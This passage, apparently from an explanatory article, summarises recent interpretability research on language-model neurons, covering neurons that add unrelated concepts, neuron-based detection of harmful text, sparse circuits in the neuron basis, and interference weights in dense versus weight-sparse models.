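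At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) by looking at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because that figure doesn't count a neuron that adds one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

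In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This supports the view that the neurons carry readable information, though it's possible to find a useful neuron without understanding the rest.

Circuits made of ordinary neurons may also be compact. To find circuits, many researchers first train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a long list. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as these features. If so, researchers may not need the autoencoder to find compact circuits.

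But the connections between neurons can be hard to read even when the neurons themselves are readable. A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread explains that components that never work together can still have large weights between them, because they share a limited set of channels. In the example of three concepts in two channels, each concept had an overlap of −0.5 with the others, and a list of connections would include these overlaps even if they served no purpose. Researchers call such connections interference weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the main advantage of weight-sparse models is that they have no interference weights, and the drawback is the cost of training them.

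A neuron can have a clear function even if most of its thousands of weights have no describable role of their own, so the low rates for single weights in dense models are compatible with Cammarata's high rate for neurons. The dense models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested were far smaller than Qwen3-32B, so their results don't show how readable the weights of a large model are.
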